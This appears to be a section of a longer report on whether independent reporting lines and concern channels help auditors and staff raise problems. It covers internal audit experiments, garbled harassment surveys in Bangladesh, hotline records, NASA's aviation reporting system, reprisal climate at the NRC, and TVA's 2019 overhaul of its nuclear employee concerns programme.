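Internal auditors who report functionally to the board usually do so through its audit committee, the group of directors that oversees accounts and audits. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, noted that nobody had systematically tested whether this arrangement brings the expected benefits. Their experiment compared reporting to the audit committee with reporting to management by having 172 experienced internal auditors assess the risk of fraud at different levels of underlying risk.

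According to later writers who cite the experiment, auditors who reported to the audit committee felt more personally threatened when they had a high risk to report, and rated the risk lower, than auditors who reported to management. This result is awkward for advocates of separation because simple versions of the incentive argument predict the opposite.

One possible explanation is that an auditor who reports to the directors goes over the heads of managers who still control the auditor's daily access to people and records, and often the administrative side of the job. Telling a manager privately that the fraud risk is high is an ordinary part of the work, but telling the directors is closer to an accusation, and the auditor has to keep working with the same managers afterwards. If this is what happened, the arrangement failed because it sent findings to the board but left much of the power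 over the auditor with the managers.

Another explanation is that auditors are more cautious about alarming directors, who meet a few times a year and may react strongly. Such caution could be honest, and some of the higher risk ratings given to management could have been too high. The two explanations call for different remedies. To tell them apart, an experiment would have to vary who receives the report separately from who controls the auditor's career. It would also need a case with a known correct risk rating, so that a lower rating can be identified as an error.

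The experiment put nobody's job at risk, which is normally a weakness but here partly strengthens the result. Auditors who wanted to give the professionally approved answer would have been bolder in front of the audit committee, so it is hard to attribute their being less bold to a wish to please the researchers. Still, one experiment with 172 people is thin evidence for choosing a reporting line, and judging fraud is very different from judging a weld.

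In the same experiment, Norman and colleagues also tried breaking the fraud assessment into smaller judgements, a technique already studied with external auditors. They found that it affected internal auditors differently and did not bring the expected benefits. Methods that work on auditors from outside firms, as in Gujarat, may therefore not work on employees, even when the task is nearly the same.

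### Hotlines inside and outside the company

Researchers have also used written scenarios to study concern channels, including whether staff would rather call a hotline run by their own company or by an outside firm. Participants read about a fraud and rate how likely they would be to report it. An outside firm is further from the manager who might retaliate, but callers may doubt that it understands the work or can get anything done. Small details in the scenario, such as what happened to the last person who called, could easily change the ratings. Participants are also only saying what they would do, with nothing at risk, and a written scenario reproduces the fear of retaliation poorly.

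A field experiment in Bangladesh gives more useful evidence, although its main purpose was different. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment, which was carried out with a clothing manufacturer that employs more than 25,000 people. Senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers and suspected that they were seeing only a small part of the problem. Interviewers from an outside research institute telephoned 2,245 workers at two factories and asked about threats, physical harassment and sexual harassment by their direct supervisors.

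Among workers asked ordinary direct questions, only 1.5% reported physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment, even though the interviewers were outsiders who had promised confidentiality. A different method of recording the answers produced estimates several times higher. If the higher estimates are right, most of the harassed workers who were asked directly did not report it. Company staff did not interview anyone in the experiment, so it cannot show whether workers disclose more to outsiders than to insiders.

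### Recording some answers as "yes"

Hard garbling, the method that raised the figures, applies the idea from the whistleblowing models that people will report more if a report on file is weaker evidence of what they said.

The interviewer first explains that the system records every "yes" as a "yes", but also records some "no" answers as "yes". The file will show "yes" for at least one answer in five, whatever people reply. The interviewer then asks, for instance, whether the worker's supervisor has hit them in the past year, without knowing whether the system will change a "no". Anyone who later obtains the file will see "yes" beside the names of many workers who answered "no".

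Suppose 57 of 1,000 workers answer "yes". The system changes a fifth of the 943 "no" answers, about 189, to "yes", so the file contains about 246 "yes" answers. A supervisor who obtained the file would know that fewer than one in four of the workers marked "yes" had accused anybody, and any of them could plausibly say that the system had changed their answer.

The researchers can still work out how many workers said "yes" in total. If q is the share who said it, the recorded share r is

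r = q + 0.2 × (1 − q), which gives q = (r − 0.2) / 0.8.

In the example, r is about 0.2456, so q is 0.057, which matches the 57 workers who started with a complaint. The estimate is good for a large group but does not show with certainty whether any individual had a complaint.

In small groups, chance can distort the estimate. If the system changed each answer independently, a team of seven might get four automatic complaints or none. Boudreau and colleagues therefore favour fixing the number of automatic complaints in advance, either for the whole sample or for each team. They accept that this makes the estimates more precise but gives workers less protection if the data leak, because someone who knows the fixed number can subtract it.

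An older technique leaves the randomising to the worker, who rolls a die in private, says "yes" on a 1 or 2 regardless of the truth, and answers truthfully otherwise. A frightened worker can ignore the die and say "no". The more people do this, the more a "yes" looks like a real accusation, which gives the next worker a stronger reason to ignore the die. Hard garbling avoids this problem because the worker does not do the randomising.

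| Supervisor's behaviour | Reported when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling | Relative increase | Estimated share of workers, all garbled surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% | 13.5% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% | 5.7% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% | 7.7% |

The relative increases are large partly because few workers had reported physical or sexual harassment directly. In percentage points, the three effects are about the same size. Each has a standard error of around 2 points, so the true increase could reasonably be anywhere from about 1 point to about 8. The last column combines several versions of the garbled survey, so it does not exactly match the sum of the columns before it.

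The researchers tried two gentler methods alongside garbling. In one, the interviewer chatted with the worker first to build trust. In the other, the interviewer did not ask who the worker's supervisor was or which production team the worker belonged to. Neither clearly increased reporting. The second result matters for concern channels because the protection investigators can most often offer is to leave identifying details out of the file. Without knowing the workers' teams, the researchers also could not tell whether complaints involved a few supervisors or many.

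Recording each worker's team allowed the researchers to see how reports were distributed across teams. Among teams with an average of seven workers surveyed, 72% had at least one worker who reported threats, 40% sexual harassment and 25% physical harassment. Most victims were the only one on their team. Where at least one worker reported a particular kind of mistreatment, the estimated chance that a teammate reported the same kind was 17% for threats, 14% for physical harassment and 8% for sexual harassment. A rule requiring two complainants before an investigation would therefore have missed most cases. *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, adds that the researchers advised the company against dismissing every offending supervisor because there were too many, and suggested working on supervisors' behaviour and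 company norms instead.

Some of the additional complaints may be false. A confused worker might say "yes" because the interviewer has just said that many answers will be "yes", and a worker with a grudge can falsely accuse a supervisor at less risk. Boudreau and colleagues also had interviewers tell workers in the garbling group that their answers were "fully protected" and that reporting an issue was safe. The script for direct questions did not include this reassurance at that point, so part of the effect could come from the reassurance rather than the garbling.

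Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2025) designed a larger experiment partly to settle these points. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* sets out their plan to survey 5,377 workers at factories that supply an international clothing company, with interviews from late December 2025 to February 2026. This time the direct and garbled scripts would give reassurances as similar as possible. Interviewers would also ask about fatal accidents at the factory, so that the researchers could compare the answers with newspaper reports and see whether garbling produces false complaints. According to the plan, two intermediate surveys had already reproduced the main result.

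The new experiment also compares changing 20% of answers with changing 1%. In the example of 1,000 workers, a 1% rate would add only about 9 false complaints to the 57 real ones. Roughly six in seven workers marked "yes" would then have made an accusation, which gives them little statistical protection. If workers report just as readily at 1%, they presumably value having any possible denial at all, and an organisation could then follow up individual answers with far fewer wasted investigations.

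### Applying the results to safety work

A nuclear plant can use repeat measurements as Gujarat did. A second team can re-examine a weld, or compare a sample of inspection records with the gate log, to check whether the first auditor was right. This works for facts that don't change between visits, but it works poorly for an auditor's judgement that a crew is under too much pressure to do its inspections properly. A second auditor who disagrees may have a different opinion, or may have visited in a quieter week.

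Garbled answers have a different limitation, which is that they don't identify specific defects. A plant could ask its maintenance staff whether a supervisor has told them to sign inspection forms before the inspection, and learn roughly how common the practice is, but not which pipe to cut open. A technician who knows of a particular bad weld has to describe it to someone, and the description may be enough to identify the technician. A garbled survey therefore can't replace an employee concerns programme, though the plant could use it to decide where to send its inspectors.

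Garbled questions may be more valuable as a measure of fear, which a simple count of concerns can't provide. If a plant puts the same question directly to a random half of its staff and in garbled form to the other half, the gap between the two sets of answers estimates how much people are holding back. Repeating the survey after a reorganisation would help to show whether the plant had become safer or its staff more frightened. However, a survey at a single site would detect only large changes. The Bangladesh estimates had standard errors of about 2 points with some 2,100 respondents, and a survey of 500 would probably have errors about twice that size.

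None of these experiments moved a real safety department from one manager to another. Norman and colleagues came closest, with an exercise in which auditors assessed fraud. A company with a single safety department cannot randomise such a move, but one with twenty sites could move its auditors to a different manager site by site in random order, then have outsiders re-examine a sample of records at every site. The share of records that the auditors had got wrong would be a better outcome than the number of findings, which is as ambiguous as the number of concerns. In practice, companies move their auditors for their own reasons, sometimes just after an accident or a scandal, and a before-and-after comparison of findings then mixes the effect of the move with the effect of whatever prompted it.

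## What company records and staff surveys show

Most of the evidence on real audit departments and hotlines comes from company records and staff surveys, because companies rarely let researchers decide where auditors sit in the organisation. These sources cover far more workplaces than the experiments in Gujarat and Bangladesh. But each company chose how to organise its checking, often for reasons that also affect how much goes wrong.

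### Two million hotline reports

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires US public companies to have an internal channel for reports of accounting problems. For years, outsiders had little idea whether employees used these channels. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 companies, using records from NAVEX Global, the largest hotline provider. The records included the type of problem reported, whether the person was anonymous, how often managers opened the file and how the case ended, but not the text of the reports.

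Personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination made up 54.9% of reports, workplace safety 8.1% (around 160,000 reports), and accounting problems 0.7%. Many of the safety reports presumably concerned problems such as blocked exits and missing gloves rather than ones such as falsified weld records.

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more reports later had fewer and smaller government fines and material lawsuits. This fits the prediction that reports alert managers to problems in time to fix them, rather than the prediction that more reports mean more problems and therefore more lawsuits and fines. According to Ethical Systems' summary of the research, *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, each additional standard deviation of hotline use was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and 9.1% less in total settlements.

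This is good evidence against treating a busy hotline as a sign of a bad company, but weaker evidence that the hotline prevented lawsuits. Managers who advertise a hotline and read what comes in probably also train supervisors better and settle disputes earlier, and those habits could reduce lawsuits even if nobody called. Companies that used their hotlines more were also typically older and more profitable. Stubben and Welch controlled for related variables, but no record measures how seriously managers take bad news. Measuring lawsuits after the reports makes it less likely that the lawsuits caused the reports, but good management could still have caused both more reports and fewer lawsuits.

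Fewer fines might not mean less wrongdoing. An employee who complains internally and gets a reasonable answer may never go to a regulator, even if the company doesn't fix the problem. Reports about accounting fell as a share of all internal reports after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offered money to people who reported to the authorities. Some employees may have gone to the authorities instead of reporting internally, although growth in other kinds of report could also have lowered the share.

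Stubben and Welch (2018) wrote in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* that more reports indicate that management is trying to address problems early. That may be true on average, but a rise in reports at a single company remains ambiguous.

The opposite mistake, aiming for no reports at all, seems to be common. According to NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, many executive teams told the researchers that this was their goal. NAVEX sells hotlines and gains from the idea that more reports are better, but zero reports is still a poor target because a company can reach it by not telling employees that the hotline exists.

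*The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* (2017) used US government records of whistleblower cases to compare the companies involved with control companies over time. Misreporting and aggressive tax practices fell after the allegations, and the effect lasted at least two years. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of companies with busy and quiet hotlines, but employees tend to complain when conduct is unusually bad, so some improvement might have followed anyway. The study covers allegations that had reached the government, so it cannot show what internal reports achieve.

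### Pilots' reports and the move to NASA

In American aviation, a different organisation took over a channel for reporting safety concerns because the intended users distrusted the one receiving their reports. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's crew.

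The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme in 1975 to collect reports of such near misses. The programme offered limited protection from punishment, but pilots were reluctant to describe their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. In April 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to discipline pilots, took over receiving and analysing the reports under the name Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares its findings. The FAA still pays for the system and generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days.

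The system received a few thousand reports a year in the late 1970s and around 100,000 a year by the late 2010s. Air traffic increased over that period, electronic filing made reporting easier, and from the 1990s airlines set up their own reporting programmes, many of which forward reports to NASA, so the move to NASA cannot account for all of the growth. The FAA had run its version for less than a year, which provides little earlier data for comparison. Pilots also have a personal reason to file, since a report can save them from a suspension. The history does show that a channel can attract reports on a large scale when the recipient cannot punish the sender and the regulator limits its own power to do so. To copy this arrangement, a company would have to limit its own power to punish as well as use an outside recipient.

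### Independence, competence and the next job

The closest equivalent to the hotline research for internal auditors is *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016), which surveyed 189 heads of internal audit at Fortune 1000 companies about the 2009 financial year. It measured competence by the average budgeted hourly cost of audit staff, used several measures of independence, and compared both with the quality of the companies' financial reports. Internal audit was an effective check on those reports only where auditors were both competent and independent.

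The result fits the earlier example, in which an auditor had to both find a defect and report it. If either step is very unlikely, improving the other helps very little. If a company moves its auditors to a new reporting line and loses the three people who understood the work, its audits may get worse even though the department is more independent.

Hourly cost is a crude measure of competence, because an expensive auditor may know accounting well but nothing about welding. The 189 companies make up less than a fifth of the Fortune 1000, and the heads of audit were describing their own departments.

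Many companies use internal audit as a training post for future managers. A promising employee spends two or three years there, learns how the business works, and moves into line management, sometimes in a unit they have audited. William Messier and colleagues reported in 2011 that companies with this practice paid higher fees to their external auditors. In an accompanying experiment, external auditors rated internal auditors in such departments as less objective, but no less competent. Margaret Christ and colleagues found in 2015 that companies with this practice had lower-quality financial reports, although certain safeguards appeared to offset the difference.

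These findings make it harder to say who controls an auditor's career. An auditor in a training post may belong to a department that reports to the board, but if the auditor hopes to become a maintenance supervisor next year, the maintenance manager has a great deal to offer regardless of the reporting line. Inexperience could explain part of the difference in financial reports, since people who rotate through audit leave about when they have learned the job. Rotation also has benefits, because a manager who once worked in audit may understand findings more quickly. A company could keep rotation but bar auditors from moving to any unit they had recently audited.

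### Orders to change a finding

Larry Rittenberg, an emeritus professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Patricia Miller, a partner at Deloitte, asked heads of internal audit in North America about pressure from their superiors. The Journal of Accountancy reports that 494 responded. According to Accounting Today's *Corporate Pressure Threatens Objectivity of Internal Auditors*, 54.7% said that someone had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important finding, 49.0% had been told to stay out of high-risk areas, and 31.5% had been told to work in low-risk areas so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against someone else.

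The first figure attracted the most attention, but the second may matter more for safety. An audit that never took place leaves less trace than a softened finding, and the head of audit can blame the gap in the plan on a staff shortage. The third figure illustrates how an executive with power over auditors can use them against people. Employees who have seen that happen have good reason to avoid the audit department.

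The question covered anything that had happened "at least once", so someone with thirty years in the job had more chances to say yes than someone with three. The answers do not show how many auditors had complied. An order to modify a finding can also be proper, for instance when the auditor has misread a document. Executives who apply pressure may believe they are helping. Miller's slides on the research define political pressure to include attempts to manipulate audit reports to protect the organisation, as well as attempts for personal benefit.

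A later and much larger survey used more specific wording. The magazine CFO reported that 23% of more than 14,500 auditors in 166 countries said they had been directed to suppress or significantly modify a finding or report they believed to be valid. Another 11% chose "prefer not to answer". Rittenberg, who wrote the report on this survey, added the two for a "pressure score" of 34%. Among only those who answered the question, the share who reported pressure was about 26%. The 34% figure may be closer to the truth, since people who have never been pressured have little reason to refuse the question, but some people refuse any question about their employer.

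The source of the pressure depended on rank. Barclay Simpson's *Are internal auditors under pressure to suppress findings?*, a recruitment firm's summary, reports that heads of audit most often named the chief executive (38%), while ordinary audit staff most often named their own department (44%). A reporting line to the board might protect a head of audit from the chief executive, but it would do little for a junior auditor whose own boss softens the draft, perhaps because the chief executive has already pressed the boss to do so. The junior auditor needs to be able to record a disagreement where the head of audit cannot remove it.

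### Fear of reprisal inside the nuclear regulator

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission advises plant owners on how to make employees feel safe to speak, but it has the same difficulty with its own staff. Employees who disagree with the agency's positions can use two formal processes, the non-concurrence process and the differing professional opinion programme. The agency's Office of Enforcement studied fear of reprisal among the staff, and the agency released a partly redacted version of the study in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018).

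The share of respondents to the agency's employee survey who thought it was usually safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, with most of the gain coming before 2009. But the office estimated from two sets of surveys that about 20% of employees still believed speaking up could lead to reprisal. About 15% said they would not use the formal processes, and around four in five of those gave fear of negative consequences as a reason.

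The NRC has historically treated 20% as the level at which fear of retaliation at a nuclear plant may need the attention of the plant's managers. *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018), a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, claims more in its title than the 20% figure can support, because the NRC's guideline is not absolute and does not by itself prove that an environment is chilled. The office wrote that the data did not conclusively show either widespread reprisal or a chilled work environment. But by the NRC's own practice with plants, its managers had reason to address the result.

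The office could find only about five official reports of reprisal for raising safety concerns or differing views in three years, and could not tell how they had ended. Over a similar period, the agency received about 30 complaints a year under its anti-harassment policy, which covered characteristics such as race, sex and disability but not technical dissent. The difference may reflect how often each kind of conduct occurs. However, the anti-harassment policy specified where to complain and required an inquiry, while no comparable procedure existed for an engineer whose appraisal fell after a disagreement.

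Employees may also have doubted that the available channels were independent. The office noted that a grievance could go to the same managers the employee was accusing, and that the Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, could decline to investigate and refer the matter back to them. In a 2010 audit, the Inspector General had confirmed several cases in which an employee filed a non-concurrence and then received a lower appraisal score in the next rating period. The auditors could not establish that the filing had caused the lower score, but frightened colleagues would probably have been deterred even without proof.

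In February 2020 a consulting firm surveyed the staff again for the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020). Scores were lower than in 2015 in all 12 comparable categories, and significantly lower in nine. This was the largest drop between consecutive surveys in the seven conducted since 1998. Among the safety questions, the biggest falls since 2012 were in confidence that managers properly resolve reported safety issues and in the belief that the agency's culture encourages people to raise concerns. The agency had been shrinking, replacing leaders and changing how it worked all at once, so nobody can tell which change lowered the scores. The consultants wrote that scores often fall during major change, but that these had fallen further than they would typically expect.

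Senior and middle managers rated almost every category much more favourably than the agency as a whole did. Staff without supervisory duties rated every category lower than the agency as a whole, and the difference was statistically significant for the processes for differing views. Managers who judge a concern channel by their own experience of speaking up will therefore tend to overrate it.

Other federal agencies have similar problems. *Stifling Dissent*, the Project On Government Oversight's review of dissent channels at six agencies, found that many employees considered the channels a waste of time and feared retaliation, though some who had used them reported no retaliation. Few public cases showed that using a channel had changed a policy. Employees who expect no result have little reason to take even a small risk, so removing the fear of reprisal would solve only part of the problem.

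Other critics of the NRC think its dissent processes take too much effort. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), based on a workshop, recommended matching the response to the safety significance of the disagreement. That would save time on minor disputes, but a manager who has taken a side in a dispute is poorly placed to decide whether it is minor.

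### Who chooses the structure, and who answers the survey

Companies' reasons for choosing a structure can bias comparisons in either direction. A careful board may give its auditors independence, hire skilled accountants and insist on honest figures, and researchers may then attribute the effects of all three to independence. But a company may also strengthen its auditors because a scandal forced it to, which can make independence look responsible for bad accounts it did not cause. Controlling for size and profits does not distinguish these two kinds of company. Changes imposed by a regulator or court are more informative because the company did not choose the timing, although regulators usually intervene where things have already gone wrong.

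Surveys can miss staff who are afraid to speak up, because they may not respond. In 2015, 70% of NRC staff took part, and 77% of those who answered the question thought it was usually safe to speak up. The true figure was about 54% if all the non-respondents felt unsafe, and about 84% if they all felt safe. In 1998 only 56% took part, and the same calculation gives a range of about 25% to 69%. The ranges overlap, so the surveys alone cannot strictly prove that the climate improved, although non-response would have to follow a very odd pattern for there to have been no improvement.

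Participation rose from 70% in 2015 to 76% in 2020 while the scores fell. Part of the fall could come from unhappy employees who ignored the earlier survey but answered the later one.

Staff surveys don't include people who have resigned. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Safeguarding Public Trust* reports that the NRC began 2025 with about 2,800 full-time-equivalent employees, and that more than 400 people left during the year while 63 joined. If the people most worried about safety or reprisal were among those who left, the next survey's results could improve even if conditions had not improved for anyone who stayed.

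## The Tennessee Valley Authority's reorganised concerns programme

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), an electricity company owned by the US federal government, runs three nuclear plants: Sequoyah and Watts Bar in Tennessee and Browns Ferry in Alabama. In 2019 it removed the staff of its employee concerns programme from their posts and started a new version with different people. Many public documents describe the change, partly because TVA has its own Inspector General, whose office had interviewed the concerns staff twice in the previous three years.

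According to the Times Free Press article *Changes to TVA's whistleblower program draw fire from critics*, the first reactor at TVA's Watts Bar plant was within weeks of starting up in 1985 when employees raised concerns about its welds and wiring. The review and repairs that followed helped delay the reactor by more than a decade.

### Watts Bar and two NRC orders

In 2009 the NRC issued TVA a confirmatory order, which makes actions that a company has agreed to take legally binding. The order followed two investigations at Browns Ferry, one of which found that TVA had demoted a maintenance mechanic for questioning its compliance with the fitness-for-duty rules. It covered all three plants.

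Staff surveys suggest that the order did not solve the problem. In 2013 Watts Bar ranked in the lowest tenth of the industry for safety culture, according to the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *NTD Consulting Group, LLC's Assessment of Tennessee Valley Authority's Evaluation* (2017), a review by nuclear consultants. The concerns programme ranked in the bottom quarter of the industry at Watts Bar and Sequoyah but in the second quarter at Browns Ferry. All three plants shared one company-wide programme, so the programme's structure probably does not explain the difference.

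In March 2016 the NRC concluded that a chilled work environment existed in the operations department at Watts Bar, whose staff run the reactors. Operators thought they would risk retaliation if they used some of the available routes to raise safety concerns. In its letter announcing the finding, *Chilled Work Environment for Raising and Addressing Safety Concerns* (2016), the NRC reported no serious safety violations. But it had information that people outside the control room had unduly influenced licensed operators, and it questioned whether the concerns programme had been effective. It also wrote that the programme and other sources had given managers chances to spot the deterioration, and that managers had not fully acted on them. A better concerns programme would not have done much to fix managers' failure to act fully on those chances.

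The NRC asked TVA to check whether it was still complying with the 2009 order. A year later, NRC inspectors reported that TVA had not met some of the order's requirements and had given the regulator inaccurate information about them. After mediation in June 2017, the NRC issued a second confirmatory order, in which TVA agreed to take corrective actions. The Southeast Compact Commission's *Public Meeting Held re Safety Concerns at Watts Bar Nuclear Power Plant* calls the list of these actions extensive.

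The NRC received 34 allegations about Watts Bar in 2016, more than about any other US plant. Sequoyah came second with 18, and no plant outside TVA had more than 12. Sixteen of the 34 arrived in the last four months of the year, after TVA had begun its corrective actions. The Inspector General read the rise as a warning that staff still did not trust the internal channels. It could also mean that the NRC's letter, which TVA had to announce to the workforce, had convinced more people that the regulator would listen.

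### A concerns programme inside Nuclear Oversight

TVA kept its concerns staff outside the plant managers' chain of command. Each plant had one concerns representative, and the programme's senior manager reported directly to the vice president of Nuclear Oversight, according to a footnote in the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Nuclear Oversight Work Environment Follow-Up* (2018). Quality assurance staff reported to the same vice president through a general manager.

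The reporting line given in the footnote ends at the vice president. The Inspector General's office had addressed its previous evaluation to the chief nuclear officer, the executive in charge of TVA's nuclear business, and asked him to assess the leadership skills of Nuclear Oversight's managers, so the vice president presumably answered to him. If so, the concerns programme was separate from each plant but shared a superior with all three. Quality assurance staff had less separation, because an auditor's complaint about Nuclear Oversight's management would have gone to a programme that reported to the same vice president.

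The earlier evaluation, the TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Work Environment for Nuclear Oversight* (2016), drew on interviews with 45 people in May and June 2016: 33 in quality assurance, four in the concerns programme and eight managers. Evaluators asked everyone in the group except administrative staff the same questions. They returned between January and March 2018 and interviewed all 48 members, including nine managers. By then the group also included quality control inspectors, who examine materials and equipment directly.

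| Answers from staff without management roles | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality assurance: not free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation | 3 of 33 | 5 of 24 |
| Concerns programme: same answer | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Quality control and administration: same answer | Not interviewed | 4 of 11 |
| All groups: same answer | 6 of 37 (16%) | 12 of 39 (31%) |
| All groups: not free to report a nuclear safety, technical or quality concern without fear | 4 of 37 (11%) | 3 of 39 (8%) |
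| All groups: had felt pressure to change a report | 5 of 37 (14%) | 4 of 39 (10%) |

The 31% figure later reached the US Senate, where it sounded worse than it was. It covers concerns of every kind, and most of the people who gave this answer were thinking of business processes and personal matters, or of how earlier concerns had gone. All 39 said they would report a nuclear safety problem, and 36 felt free to do so without fear. However, one employee said Nuclear Oversight managers had discouraged them from writing up nuclear safety problems.

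Part of the increase from 16% to 31% also comes from the 11 people in jobs that the evaluators had left out in 2016. Among quality assurance and concerns staff alone, the share rose from 16% to 29%, but the number of people rose only from six to eight, and the group had shrunk.

The concerns staff's answers are harder to dismiss, even though only four people gave them, because a technician who wanted to report a supervisor through the programme had only one local representative to go to at each of these plants. Three of the four representatives were themselves afraid of retaliation. The Inspector General cited this 2016 result as 75% of a work group, according to the Times Free Press article *TVA inspector general says safety culture problems remain at Watts Bar*, and concluded that the programme itself had a chilled work environment.

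In 2016, ten of the 37 checkers thought someone had influenced their work, though two of them did not consider the influence negative. Some said others had edited their reports to soften the issues. At two of the three plants, the quality assurance manager had come on rotation from a plant job, and colleagues worried that people on rotation would play down findings for fear of the plant's later reaction. TVA compared its practice with that of eight other nuclear companies, found that all of them had used rotation, and added training on independence. Several staff still had the same worry in 2018.

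The 2018 interviews also showed problems within the concerns programme itself. Most of its four employees said they trusted its senior manager less than before, and some described relationships among the staff as beyond repair. Team-building efforts had made things worse.

### A dispute over two dismissals

In September 2018 the concerns programme clashed with the corporate unit that handles TVA's dealings with the NRC. Managers there wanted to remove two employees, both of whom had criticised the same senior manager. Deanna Fults, a senior programme manager in the concerns office, sent her superior a memo titled *General Concerns with Recent Proposed Adverse Actions in Nuclear Regulatory Affairs* (Fults, 2018). She warned that TVA might appear to be pushing out the employees who spoke up, and that others might then keep quiet. She counted 11 reports to the programme from or about the unit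 since 2015.

TVA's human resources department had already written a report suggesting that one of the two employees might himself be creating a chilled work environment. Nobody told the concerns programme, whose job was to watch for such environments, and its staff had to ask for a copy on the day of the meeting about his removal. When the programme's senior manager asked why it had not been told, the vice president in charge of the unit replied that he had doubts about the programme's reputation and that it always found management to be the problem.

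One of the files Fults attached does not fit that complaint, because it describes a case in which the programme mostly sided with management. In 2016 an investigator from the programme examined an employee's claim that the same senior manager had retaliated against them for raising safety concerns. After 22 interviews, the investigator found legitimate reasons for management's actions and ruled the claim unsubstantiated, but also listed management behaviour that needed to improve. The vice president may have had other cases in mind.

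TVA went ahead with at least one of the dismissals. Insurance Journal's *Labor Dept Rules Tennessee Utility Illegally Fired Whistleblower* (2020) reports that TVA cited insubordination, but the Labor Department ruled that the evidence did not support this. The department concluded that TVA had acted against the employee because she took part in an internal investigation of the work environment. This appears to be the case the department announced in August 2019, when it ordered TVA to reinstate a former employee and pay her $123,460 in back wages. Such findings rest on reasonable cause, and an employer can contest them before a judge.

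### The change of 2019

TVA told its nuclear employees about the new programme in May 2019. The change ended five jobs across the three plants and the company's Chattanooga offices. The Inspector General's office had counted five people in the programme a year earlier (four staff and their senior manager), so TVA seems to have replaced everyone. Timothy Rausch, the chief nuclear officer, said that TVA had not fired any of them and that they could apply for other jobs in the company, but that they did not qualify for the new concerns posts (Associated Press, 2019).

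The new representatives were to spend much more time in the field, talking to workers and building relationships with employees and managers, so they could find problems sooner. Rausch said staff in the old programme had sometimes waited for issues to come to them. He wanted people with different skills and experience who could notice a decline early.

This argument resembles the case for embedding. TVA also had evidence that the old programme needed to change. The NRC had questioned its effectiveness in 2016, the consultants had found that staff distrusted it, and the programme's own employees had said their team barely functioned. According to employee feedback cited in an internal memo, the programme was not an effective alternative route for concerns.

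More field time could also weaken the programme. A representative who depends on good relationships with managers would put those relationships at risk by reporting a manager. And a technician with a serious accusation may not want to be seen talking to even a friendly concerns representative on the plant floor.

Greg Boerschig, the vice president of Nuclear Oversight, described the aim more bluntly in a presentation on 30 May. He defined success as employees understanding that their own leaders would solve their problems, and called the concerns programme "truly a secondary path". The employees who most need a concerns programme are those whose supervisor is the problem, although most safety problems at a plant do need a line manager to fix them. By August, in answers to The News Courier, TVA was describing supervisors, the concerns programme, the Inspector General and the NRC as "multiple,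 equal paths".

The documents contain less about reporting lines after the change than before it. In a memo of 14 May, TVA promised that concerns staff would "remain independent from management in its reporting structure", but it did not name a superior. The word "remain" and Boerschig's role in presenting the new programme both suggest that TVA left the reporting line unchanged. If so, the reorganisation changed who did the job and how they were supposed to do it, but the staff still reported to the same vice president.

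### The objections

Billie Pirner Garde, a Washington lawyer, represented four of the five displaced employees. She argued that the old programme had given TVA's managers their only honest view of a dysfunctional organisation, and that senior managers had spent years removing people who told them their own conduct was the cause. She also claimed that 90% of employees who answered surveys had confidence in the programme. TVA cited employee feedback to argue the opposite. Both claims could be accurate if the questions or the groups surveyed differed, and confidence had varied between plants in 2013.

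On 4 June 2019 Garde petitioned the NRC to remind TVA employees of their right to raise safety concerns, to stop the change, and to make TVA present the new programme to the regulator and the public. A month later Hon (2019), in *Screening result of 2.206 petition regarding TVA ECP Changes*, told her that none of these requests warranted immediate action because she had not shown an immediate safety concern. The NRC dropped the first request, which did not ask for enforcement, and sent the other two to a review board. Hon (2020), in *Initial Assessment Result of the 2.206 Petition Regarding TVA Employee Concern Program*, gave her the board's initial assessment in April 2020. By then TVA had been using the new programme for at least eight months.

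In response to a freedom of information request about the change, the NRC searched three of its offices and its regional office and found one document, a template for answering press questions. The search excluded allegation files, which might have held more, but the result suggests that the NRC had not examined the plan in depth before TVA announced it, even though TVA was under two orders about its work environment. An NRC spokesman said that TVA had informed the agency of the new programme and that each company decides how to maintain a good work environment.

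On 24 July, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts called the plan an "alarming shift" towards having employees take their concerns to management, and quoted the 31% figure. Among other things, he asked the NRC whether the new programme gave employees an independent channel, and whether removing the concerns staff would improve or worsen the work environment.

### The NRC's answers

The NRC chairman replied on 21 August. In the accompanying *Responses to Questions*, the agency did not say whether it considered the new channel independent. It pointed out that it requires no particular programme and that its orders to TVA did not specify how to run one. The orders required only that TVA offer departing employees an interview with the concerns staff and train those staff in employee protection.

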